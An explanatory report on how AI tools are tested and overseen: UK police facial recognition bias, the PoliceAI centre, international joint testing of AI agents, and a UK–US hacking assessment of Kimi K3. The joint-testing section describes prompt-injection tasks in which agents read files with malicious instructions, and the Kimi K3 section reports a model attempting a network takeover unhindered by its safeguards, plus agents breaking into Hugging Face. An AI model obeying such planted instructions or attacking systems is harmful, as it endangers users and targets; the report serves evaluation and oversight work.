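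Police had a reasonable argument for a lower threshold, because a missed match can leave a dangerous person free. They could also say that trained staff check every candidate, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a wrong match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

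The secrecy is harder to defend. At the usual rate, police would have made about 350,000 searches between the reversal and publication. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only about a week before the public did, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing". Even after publication, the Home Office and the NPCC would not tell the journalists which threshold was in use.

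### Measurement, choice and enforcement

NPL measured the software well. It followed international standards for biometric testing and reported both kinds of error at several thresholds, broken down by group. The small number of volunteers limits the precision of the results, but the main finding was far too large to be due to chance. A better test would probably not have changed what police did.

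NPL could report that a threshold of 0.90 removed false matches and missed 8% of people, but science could not settle how many missed suspects justify putting an innocent person on a list of candidates. The NPCC made that judgement when it chose the threshold on behalf of the forces that wanted the leads, and the people who might appear on the list had no part in it.

Nobody outside policing overruled the NPCC. NPL had no power to do so, and the ICO could have investigated but didn't know. The Home Office knew and provided the system, so it was best placed to insist on a stricter setting. A court could have considered whether the reversal met the equality duty, but only if someone who knew about it had brought a case. Jones (2025), in *Police*, says the Home Office commissioned the test so that forces could assure themselves that they were meeting that duty. The forces received the evidence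 they needed, but for over a year the public had no way to ask how they had used it.

### Streets, watchlists and officers

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a laboratory test can't fully establish how well the software will work on the street. NPL's 2022 test used real streets, but all five days were bright and sunny. The volunteers knew not to look down at their phones, and the watchlist photographs were at most two days old, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. The software found 91% of volunteers when the street was quieter and 85% when it was busier. On the busiest day it found only 77% of people shorter than 170 cm, probably because taller people hid them from the camera.

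In Cardiff, the cameras failed in 33°C heat, and the police replaced them with a single camera that recognised noticeably fewer people. NPL restored the earlier accuracy by changing the software's settings and replaying the video. Police can't rerun a live deployment with new settings, so the published figure for Cardiff is better than what that camera would have achieved live.

Police also decide who goes on the watchlist. For a watchlist of 10,000 photographs with the demographic make-up of the Metropolitan Police's arrests, Mansfield estimated that the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.60 was about one in 4,300 for Black men and below one in 10,000 for White men. With 1,000 photographs and the make-up of South Wales arrests, the rate was below one in 100,000 for every group. A short watchlist therefore protects passers-by in much the same way as a high threshold. But no accuracy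 test can show whether a particular person belongs on the list, which was one of the questions in *Bridges*.

NPL's tests also left out the officers who check the matches, although the government relies heavily on these checks. A trained operator looks at the candidates, and an investigator then reviews any match and looks for other evidence. Checking matches is difficult because the software selects people who look like the suspect, so even a wrong candidate may be convincing.

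The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined retrospective searches at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp, it found that officers had sometimes relied on possible matches without making enough other checks. Police also did not always record their searches. Ministers had asked the inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, but this is hard to establish without complete records.

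The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. The rate at the stricter threshold in 2024 was 14%. This difference suggests that police had not gone back to the stricter threshold, though searches may have been counted differently for the two figures.

Mistakes in live use can also be serious without leading to an arrest. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, said police cameras misidentified him and officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Wilding and Boffey reported that he was suing the Metropolitan Police. A laboratory test would count this as one false positive, the same as an alert that an officer dismissed at a glance.

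### A new algorithm and a watchdog

The Home Office has bought software from Idemia to replace the Cognitec software. When it published NPL's results in December 2025, it said that police could use the new algorithm at settings with no significant difference between groups, and it planned trials for early 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "without bias" and said forces could start using it in 2027. The later description omits the condition about settings, which is important because the Cognitec software also had a threshold with no false matches and police chose not to keep a stricter setting.

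NPL tested the replacement with the faces it had collected in 2022 (National Physical Laboratory, 2025), and used them again in March 2026 to test a live system made by Corsight (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Reusing the faces lets NPL compare products with little extra work. But the evidence on four systems now comes from about 400 people, and if those people are unusual in some way, every test will share the error. NIST's much larger collections would be a useful check.

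The government also plans to require independent bias testing by law. PoliceAI, a new national policing body, has its own plans for this testing. A new watchdog would oversee how police use facial recognition and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using it. The government will set detailed rules in a code of practice.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) who will decide whether a technology works well enough, how national standards will emerge and whether the watchdog will have adequate resources. He had also seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways.

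A watchdog with the power to seek an injunction could have done little in October 2024 if, like the ICO, it had not known about the test. The new law would need to make the Home Office and police share test results with the watchdog as soon as they receive them, and make forces publish the threshold they use and their reasons for any change. These duties would cost little. Police who wanted to lower a threshold to get more leads would then have to defend the decision to a watchdog that had seen the error rates.

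## Testing bodies inside policing: PoliceAI and Singapore's HTX

Most of the AI that British police are buying drafts case files, translates messages, transcribes calls or searches hours of video, rather than analysing faces. The police themselves are responsible for testing it. PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing, opened on 10 June 2026 to test AI tools for the 43 forces of England and Wales. It also chooses and adapts the tools, helps forces pay for them and encourages officers to use them.

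### Who runs PoliceAI, and on what money

PoliceAI grew out of the AI team at the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). It has around 50 employees, some with police experience and some with AI expertise, according to NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). The College of Policing, which writes national guidance for officers, hosts the centre until a planned National Police Service takes it over. Its interim director, Alex Murray, previously led the NPCC's work on AI and published its AI strategy. The Home Office funds the centre through a grant that sets annual objectives in line with the Home Secretary's priorities.

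PoliceAI has £75 million of its own, according to the government's launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. That is part of £115 million for three years of AI and automation projects, as a Home Office factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), explains. The remaining £40 million or so covers other projects, including software that blurs or cuts private details from recordings, help with non-emergency calls, and 40 live facial recognition units. In January, Science and Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) gave the impression that the whole £115 million was for the centre, but the centre's budget doesn't seem to have shrunk between then and June. A further £26 million for a national facial recognition system brings the total to £141 million, which most news reports round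 to "£140 million".

PoliceAI has £25 million a year, well under half the annual funding that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, and will spend some of it subsidising forces' software licences and training. It may also get much of its expertise from contractors. In April, BlueLight Commercial, the police's purchasing company, published *BLC0329* (2026), a notice to gauge suppliers' interest in a £12.5 million role as "lead delivery partner". The partner might help both run the testing laboratory and deliver the tools. The notice did not commit anyone to a contract, but a company with both jobs would be checking work it was paid to deliver.

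### How a tool reaches every force

Suppose a police force is trying out a case file assistant, which gathers the evidence for prosecutors and checks the file for gaps. The published documents describe its path to national use in parts, which fit together roughly as follows.

1. The force tries the tool on a problem it has. The NPCC's Problem Book lists the police problems for which it thinks AI is safest and most useful.
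2. The NPCC's science and innovation committee reviews proposals and steers the promising ones through three stages, called Engage, Evolve and Embed. In plainer words, police find an idea, test it and spread it.
3. PoliceAI's AI Lab tests the tool in a sandbox, on data rather than in live police work. It may also tune the model, write prompts for it or build a new interface.
4. A group of forces pilots it. In the first year, up to ten forces will try tools that sort, summarise and disclose digital evidence.
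5. PoliceAI offers the tool to all forces, with training and sometimes money, and works with BlueLight Commercial on national purchases.
6. Each chief constable decides whether to use it.

The College of Policing's *National innovation landscape* (2026) describes the committee and the AI Lab separately and doesn't say which decides that a tool is ready. PoliceAI leaves cybersecurity assessment to the Police Digital Service, and it leaves the ethical judgement about whether to use a tool at all to chief constables.

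The timetable is more worrying than the gaps in the procedure. According to the launch announcement, the evidence trials last through the 2026–27 financial year, and every force is due to get the tools in 2027. The announcement therefore set a date for national use before anyone had results. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, was a little more careful in her launch speech, *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, where she said the government would "look to scale" after the pilots. She also promised high-quality technical assessments. But a team that finds a serious fault late in the trials, in February 2027 for example, will have to tell ministers that their schedule is wrong.

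### "Strict standards" without a pass mark

The January announcement said that only tools meeting the centre's "strict standards" would go to all forces. PoliceAI does not appear to have published those standards, or the error rate at which a tool would fail them. There is guidance instead, most of it listed in College of Policing's *New technology guidance and APPs published* (2025). The College has produced two sets of official practice, on data ethics and data-driven technologies, and a practical guide to AI projects. The NPCC has produced a playbook, a covenant of principles, a strategy and a checklist. The practical guide, College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems*, states that it "does not introduce new obligations".

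Some of the guidance is nevertheless demanding. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* tells forces to complete a report on how the algorithm works and to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much it has already been tested. The College recommends a randomised trial as the most robust way to find out whether a tool improves police work. A force might give the case file assistant to half its investigators, chosen at random, and compare their files with those of the other half. But the College describes independent scrutiny as advisory.

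The rule about local data partly conflicts with the case for having PoliceAI. Jones argues that most products rely on the same few underlying models, so it would be pointless for each force to check them for accuracy and bias when one national team could do it once. That is true of some faults. A language model that tends to invent court dates will probably do so in both Kent and Cumbria. But a transcription tool may transcribe one region's accents more accurately than another's, and a tool that reads crime records depends on how well officers filled them in. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, says poor data entry may be a greater obstacle than the police's ageing computer systems. A small force with no data scientists will be tempted to treat the national test as the only one it needs.

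In the launch announcement, the government also promises that models will be "independently tested for accuracy and bias", building on the approach to live facial recognition, where the National Physical Laboratory is the independent tester. It has not named an equivalent for tools that handle case files, translation or video search. The AI Lab is supposed to liaise with AISI, but that does not mean AISI will test its tools. PoliceAI will also work more closely with PROBabLE Futures, an academic project on AI in criminal justice. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from that project, reports on a workshop about how to evaluate language models for police work, so the methods are still under discussion.

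None of this is certification. When the AI Lab tests a commercial product that forces want to use, the test is what ISO calls a second-party assessment, because police have an interest in using the product. If the lab has tuned the model first, the test is closer to a maker checking its own work. ISO's rules for certifiers would bar the lab from certifying a product it had helped design. A chief constable may still treat the lab's approval as a certificate, though nobody has published rules on which version of a tool the approval covers, how long it lasts or when the lab would withdraw it.

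### Seventy tools, and no list of them

Police forces were using AI before a national centre existed. The best account of the tools they have is *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), a report from PROBabLE Futures. It maps AI tools across the criminal justice system of England and Wales, from emergency calls onwards, and draws on interviews held between May 2025 and January 2026 with police officers, prosecutors, barristers, officials, oversight bodies and technology companies.

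Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) found 70 tools, of which 27 were live and around 34 were in trials or pilots. Just over half came from commercial suppliers. *England and Wales*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, counts only 27 in trials and lists more than a dozen others as "experiments" or as having unknown uses, so trials are evidently hard to distinguish from looser arrangements. About 40% of the tools use generative AI for at least one task.

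Lawal and colleagues found benefits in transcription, redaction, crime analysis and officers' welfare, provided that the tool was carefully designed for a defined problem and properly evaluated. Their main criticism is that police have adopted AI faster than the rules and evidence have developed. Police often answer worries about errors by saying that a person checks the output, but the researchers found that this check is frequently nominal.

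A more accurate tool can even make the problem worse, because people stop looking for mistakes they rarely see. As an invented example, suppose a summarising tool makes errors in 50 of every 1,000 documents, and officers who have learned to distrust it catch 45 of them, so five get through. A better version makes errors in only ten, but officers have relaxed and catch two, so eight get through. The AI Lab would therefore need to test the tool together with the officers who check it, not just the software alone.

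Errors can also build up when one tool feeds another. If a recording is transcribed, translated and summarised, and each step is right 95% of the time, all three will be right only about 86% of the time (0.95³), assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them. Evdoxia Taka, one of the researchers, warned Statewatch that a generative tool could add something to a witness statement and make a weak case look stronger, which might lead to a wrongful charge. In the West Midlands, an AI model generated a reference to a nonexistent football match involving Maccabi Tel Aviv, and Jones acknowledged that this false information entered the police force's decision-making.

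The study can't show how often any of the 70 tools fails, because interviews and a map don't measure error rates. It probably also undercounts the tools. Lawal says no single place held this information when the team began, so the researchers could only map what they found.

The government's answer is a public register, which PoliceAI is building with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. It is supposed to record what each tool does, why police use it, what the risks are and how forces reduce them. The first version was due by autumn 2026, but by early December there seemed to have been no announcement of its release.

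The register may have gaps. The Home Office expects the disclosure policy to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which Statewatch points out could exclude details that touch on investigations, commercial interests or national security. Jones says all forces will need to complete the register. *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* is less firm, saying that the government "expects" chief constables to do so and will act if they don't. Statewatch interprets this as making completion voluntary.

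The register matters most for tools that PoliceAI has no immediate plans to work on, because the public could at least see from an entry whether anyone had tested them. West Yorkshire Police use software that scores how likely a person is to reoffend, and according to the researchers, Avon and Somerset Police use another product to predict risk. Neither kind of tool is among PoliceAI's first-year priorities, which are mostly about paperwork and digital evidence. Starting where AI is mature and the savings are large is sensible for productivity, but it leaves some of the most sensitive uses for later.

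Even a complete register would be useful only if the evaluations in it were good. *Beyond Responsible AI*, published by SEBP, a society for evidence-based policing, describes a process with five steps: evaluation, reporting, entry in a register, pooling of evidence and a decision. It argues that the process fails if any step is missing.

### Six million hours

Ministers justify PoliceAI largely by the time it will save. The figure is always six million hours, but its meaning has changed. Horton's (2026) *Government's £140 million investment signals new era of AI-enabled policing* gave the January figure as "up to six million hours" a year, equal to 3,000 officers. In June, Jones gave the government's target as "at least 6 million hours", to be reached by the end of 2028, again equating it with 3,000 officers. Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours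 a year* treated this as an annual figure.

The arithmetic supports that reading. Six million hours divided among 3,000 officers is 2,000 hours each, about a year's full-time work. If six million were the total saved between the launch and the end of 2028, roughly two and a half years, it would equal only about 1,200 officers. The wording has also changed from "up to" to "at least", and the announcements don't explain why the estimate would be more certain.

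None of them gives a method either. The one part with some detail is redaction software, which the government says could save over a million hours a year if all 43 forces used it. It had supported 26 of them by June. Even if that million counts towards the six million, most of the total has no published breakdown. An accurate estimate would have to subtract the time officers spend checking the output. If a tool saves 40 minutes on a case file and the officer then needs 25 minutes to check it, the saving is 15 minutes, though it would look like 40 if the officer skipped the check.

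The other well-known claim is that AI reviewed 800 hours of footage in a kidnapping case in three hours, leading to an early guilty plea. The government names neither the force nor the product. It's also unclear how much time the software saved, since detectives might not have watched all 800 hours, and the three hours may not include the time people spent checking what it found. The guilty plea suggests that the software found something useful, but doesn't show what it missed, which would matter in a case where the missed footage cleared the suspect. Someone would have to watch a random sample of the footage the software had passed over to find out.

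### HTX: engineers on the permanent staff

Singapore has gone further in building technical skill inside its security services. HTX, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, was set up in 2019 and employs well over a thousand people. It builds and buys technology for the police and the other "Home Team" services, such as civil defence, immigration and prisons. PoliceAI, by contrast, expects to build new models only in exceptional cases, and its 50 staff will depend more on suppliers.

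HTX has let an outsider test its work at least once, when it entered an office assistant in the AI Verify Foundation's 2025 assurance pilot. HTX has its own engineers, so it still saw some value in a second opinion. But the pilot kept scores private, and an office assistant is easier to volunteer for testing than software that helps choose suspects. Little is public about how HTX tests its other tools.

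### Promoter and tester

There are good reasons to have police test police software. One example is software for disclosure, the duty to give the defence any material that might help it. A tool that finds 98% of the relevant messages would do well on most benchmarks, but an experienced investigator would ask what was in the other 2%. Police can also test on material that an outside laboratory couldn't easily obtain, such as real witness statements. Hardly anyone outside law enforcement could handle the test data for one of PoliceAI's projects, software that sorts images of child sexual abuse.

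PoliceAI is meant to test AI tools, but it also succeeds when police forces adopt them. It pays some of the forces' costs, its director wrote the police's AI strategy, and the minister responsible for it has promised that AI will save millions of hours. Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, wants the centre to test tools rigorously "and then spread them like wildfire through policing", as Statewatch reports. These incentives could weaken the testing even if nobody falsifies a result. The staff will choose the test cases, decide how many errors are acceptable and write the summary that chief constables read, and being lenient in any of these choices will help the centre meet its objectives.

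Several groups want testing, or its oversight, to move outside policing. Lawal and colleagues recommend independent national evaluation of tools beyond facial recognition. *AI in policing*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, argues for an independent central body. Liberty's campaign page, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, calls for compulsory independent testing before any system is used, a ban on systems found unsafe or discriminatory, and a regulator to enforce the rules.

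The case for an outside check is strong, but independence alone wouldn't be enough. The National Physical Laboratory's facial recognition tests were independent, and police chiefs still went back to a less strict setting after seeing the results. Moving all testing out of policing would also lose the knowledge and data that make PoliceAI worth having. It would be better to bring outsiders into the police sandbox. They could set the pass mark before a pilot starts, rerun a sample of the lab's tests on data that never leaves police custody, and publish the error rates in the register.

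An outside check is more important because PoliceAI tests once for every force. If one force buys a bad translation tool, the other 42 may notice and avoid it, but if PoliceAI approves the tool, all 43 could have it within a year. RUSI warns that centralisation concentrates risk, and gives the example of a national police data system whose cost had risen by 68% to £1.1 billion by 2021 and which was running almost six years late.

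*New inquiry* (2026), which Parliament's Home Affairs Committee announced on 25 November, asks whether a more centralised approach to police technology will bring greater benefits and what governance it needs. The committee is taking written evidence until 3 February 2027. The first pilots are due to finish around the end of March, so national use of the tools may begin before the committee reports.

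## Joint testing between countries

Governments can avoid repeating each other's work by sharing the testing of AI models, just as PoliceAI tests a tool once so that 43 police forces don't each have to. Much the same models are sold everywhere, and few countries have many people who can test them. Since November 2024, national institutes have run joint tests and agreed on some methods through an international network, but members don't have to accept each other's results.

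### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American testing centre with founding the network.

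After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cites a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus". Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year.

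The members' commitments are modest. They compare methods, meet alongside AI conferences and work towards shared ways of measuring advanced AI. The network's published aims don't oblige members to test a particular model or to act when another member finds one dangerous. Every member also has its own interests. NIST writes that the American centre's work in the network should "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the centre will keep advocating for US interests. Other governments will be slower to adopt a test method that its author presents as serving one country.

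### Nine members test AI agents

An earlier joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, and every member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members divided the work.

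| Member | Main contributions |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and ran them |
| United Kingdom | Led the cybersecurity tests and ran some of them |
| European Union | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Australia | Ran cybersecurity tests; checked Singapore's grading in English |
| Canada | Farsi; helped analyse the cybersecurity results |
| France | French; tried a different prompt for the grading models |
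| Japan | Checked Singapore's grading in English |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks; helped analyse the cybersecurity results |
| South Korea | Tested other settings and model sizes; checked Singapore's grading in English |

The fraud and leakage tests used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were direct requests for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but the agent had to read a file or web page that contained a malicious instruction. The rest were vague or careless requests, such as to post a set of tweets when one of them included a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent made a transfer.

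Singapore gave the tasks to two unnamed agents, a larger closed model (A) and a smaller open-weight model (B). Two other models and human graders then assessed the agents' work, and the human grades determined the pass rates. Depending on the language, Model A passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, and Model B between 14% and 35%. Even the worst category in the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversation, had better results than these.

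A low pass rate can reflect incompetence as well as bad behaviour, because an agent that couldn't work the tools also failed the vague tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

Language affected pass rates less consistently than one might expect. Model A did better in English than in most other languages, and its 47% pass rate in Farsi was ten points below its English score. Model B, however, passed 35% of tasks in French and only 24% in English. Each language was tested with one run of 156 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and even a ten-point gap could be due to chance. Model A's English pass rate also differs between the appendices, at 57% in the Canadian one and 60% in the French one.

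Both models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team read what the agents had done to find out more than pass rates could show. In Farsi, the agents also failed more often to use their tools, and they often finished only part of the harmful tasks they started. The team concluded that the models were probably less able to follow the malicious instructions, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

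The grading models were unreliable. One model's grades differed from the human graders' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23% to 41%. Both models were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders. When a task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts, the grading models classified the request as harmless. Errors this large could easily obscure a ten-point difference between languages.

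### Settings, faults and a mix-up

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests on two other open models, E and F. They had the models attempt each challenge in two sets of hacking challenges ten times, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of challenges affected the scores far more than any setting did. Removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions made no significant difference.

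Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped either. On the harder set, Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but it had mostly repeated itself. Model F tended to end its attempts early. McFadyen and colleagues later found that newer models make good use of much larger token budgets, so this result is probably specific to the models of 2025.

Seah and colleagues give conflicting results for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In their analysis, they report that Model E got worse at high temperatures while Model F hardly changed, but they reverse the two models in their summary of key findings. Outsiders can't rerun the test to check because the models are anonymous.

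Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one challenge gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search on the easier set found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved those challenges another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores. Institutes that planned to rely on one another's results would need to check for such faults first.

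### Guidance for the simpler tests

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. The network agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report their uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The agents exercise would not have met the last of these because it did not name its models.

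*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives fuller guidance to outside testers who use existing benchmarks and grade the answers automatically. It advises them to avoid benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, allow for the chance that a model has trained on the questions, and compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample.

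The rule on comparability matters most for sharing results. Testers should grade every model by the same criteria, but they needn't use the same prompts. This is sensible when the aim is to find out the most a model can do, because each model needs prompts that suit it. But two laboratories could both follow the guidance and report different scores for the same model because one was better at drawing out its abilities.

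The guidance does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people do harm, or how to interpret results. It therefore covers tests such as multiple-choice questions but not AISI's cyber ranges, where a government would most want a second opinion.

The network completed the guidance around its meeting in Seoul that month. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that many questions remained open. Members had listed five in February, and individual institutes answered some of them in their own posts. Singapore wrote about testing whole applications, Canada about what testers should disclose, and France about what to test when money is short, advising testers to ask first which result would change somebody's decision. These are individual institutes' views, not agreed practice. Members are to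 work on AI agents next.

### Britain and the United States test Kimi K3

Pairs of countries have gone further than the network. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and to share access to models, research and staff. They jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and AISI published the results that November and December.

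In 2026 the two institutes assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model made by Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to make its weights freely available by 27 July. The institutes reported on 23 July, so officials had the findings a few days before the weights were due.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the model runs its own code on the target. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

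The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the usual limit in the agents exercise a year earlier.

Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, though NIST emphasises that it was well behind the leading models. If its true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The true rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with anything from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders and included a deliberate way in.

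The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates are based on more kinds of task. Accepting a narrower assessment seems reasonable for a first look within a week of release.

### What smaller institutes gain and bring

In May 2026 Britain signed an agreement with Australia, whose AI Safety Institute was still being set up. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries will share information on AI capabilities and testing methods, do joint research and support the network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that staff may move between the institutes. A new institute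 could learn more from working beside experienced testers than from any document, because much of the skill is noticing when a test has gone wrong.

Anthropic agreed in 2026 to work with Australia's institute on understanding the latest AI capabilities, as Lab Online's *Australia signs AI collaboration agreement with Anthropic* (2026) reports. The agreement is a statement of intent and leaves Australia, like Britain, dependent on a company's goodwill.

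Smaller institutes contribute work and skills that a bigger budget in London wouldn't easily buy. Canada's explanation of the Farsi results depended on native speakers who could follow what the agents were doing. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks when public benchmarks for agents were scarce. South Korea ran one model at 11 temperatures, five times each, and found no significant effect on safety, a result the other members could use. None of this required a large laboratory or access to an unreleased model.

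### When one country's test could count in another

Suppose Australia wanted to rely on AISI's test of a new model instead of running its own. It would need to know which version AISI had tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many tokens the model could use and what the tasks were. AISI might not be able to share all of this, because it keeps some of its tasks secret and developers give it information in confidence. Australia would also need some reason beyond AISI's reputation to trust its work.

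In ordinary product testing, accreditation lets countries trust each other's results. The network has published guidance for testers, but no procedure for its members to assess each other's competence. The agents exercise came closest, when three institutes checked Singapore's grading in English. In a fuller version, several institutes would test the same model separately and publish how far their results differed. Measurement institutes have long compared laboratories this way. The results would show whether a gap between two countries' scores reflected the models or the testers.

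Confidential information is harder to share. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's contribution to the Seoul series, proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies and developers. Members of the network could then receive details of a jailbreak that the public could not. Existing agreements don't go that far. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), the two countries will work towards compatible testing standards. But the agreement doesn't authorise them to share classified information, so it couldn't cover anything like the NSA's classified cyber test. It also creates no legal obligations, and each side pays its own costs.

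Governments test AI systems for different things, so their laboratories' results wouldn't be interchangeable even if the laboratories trusted each other completely. China's filing test checks for prohibited content, the EU checks whether a product complies with its AI Act, and AISI measures what a model can do but doesn't issue a pass. A European regulator therefore learns almost nothing it needs to know from a Chinese filing number.

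Sharing evidence is more realistic than recognising each other's verdicts. A regulator could take another institute's test records, which Inspect already makes easy to exchange, check a sample of them and apply its own law to the results. This would save most of the labour and computing while letting each government decide what risk it will accept. Some tests would still be worth repeating, since a second laboratory may catch an error, such as a misnamed file, that the first missed.

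### The proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of its four proposed guardrails would let independent experts check whether developers are managing their models' risks. The others concern human control, openness about risks and incidents, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offers AISI's expertise to other countries.

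The G20 includes China and India, so a deal there could reach governments that the network doesn't, but it would be harder to get. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek news report based on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

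The guardrail on independent checks is also vague enough for governments to sign without changing much. It doesn't specify who would choose the experts, whether they could see a model before release, or whether a check in one country would count in another. American companies could argue that the auditors they are hiring already satisfy it, and China could say the same of its filing system.

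## Should one public body hold the expertise?

Burnham wants independent experts to check AI developers. A government could gather these experts in a single public body, as Britain has largely done with its AI Security Institute (AISI). The case for doing so has four premises: specialists are scarce, tests are expensive, developers share secrets with few outsiders, and dangerous tests need secure sites. All four are at least partly true, but they support less concentration than they first seem to.

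### Specialists are scarce

AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. They don't say how many qualified testers there are, but the size of recent projects is consistent with a small community. For example, the nonprofit METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, has placed six people inside Anthropic.

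Specialists are scarce, which is a reason to keep them together. If a country divided 20 specialists among ten regulators, each regulator would have two, and one resignation would halve its team. But regulators and private testers can't hire the specialists who join a central body. AISI has recruited good people on salaries well below those of AI companies, but it's unclear whether three or four public bodies could do the same.

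The shortage also depends on the kind of test. Changi General Hospital's test of its colonoscopy summaries took about 30 hours of staff time, and the hardest knowledge to replace was medical, so a central laboratory of AI specialists would still have needed the hospital's doctors.

### Tests are expensive

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Twenty-five investigations on that scale would use up the American testing centre's annual budget of $10 million. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the credits free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

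Building a test can cost much more than running it. Each attack on AISI's hardest network was cheap to run, but AISI first had to design and harden the network. If three institutes each built their own, together they would pay that cost three times. This is a good economic argument for concentrating the expertise in one body, though institutes can also save money by sharing. AISI already gives away its Inspect software, and a public fund could pay for computing at several laboratories.

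Private companies can also afford the work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic has named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator that will work inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, or 20 times the American centre's budget. But Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

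### Developers share secrets with few outsiders

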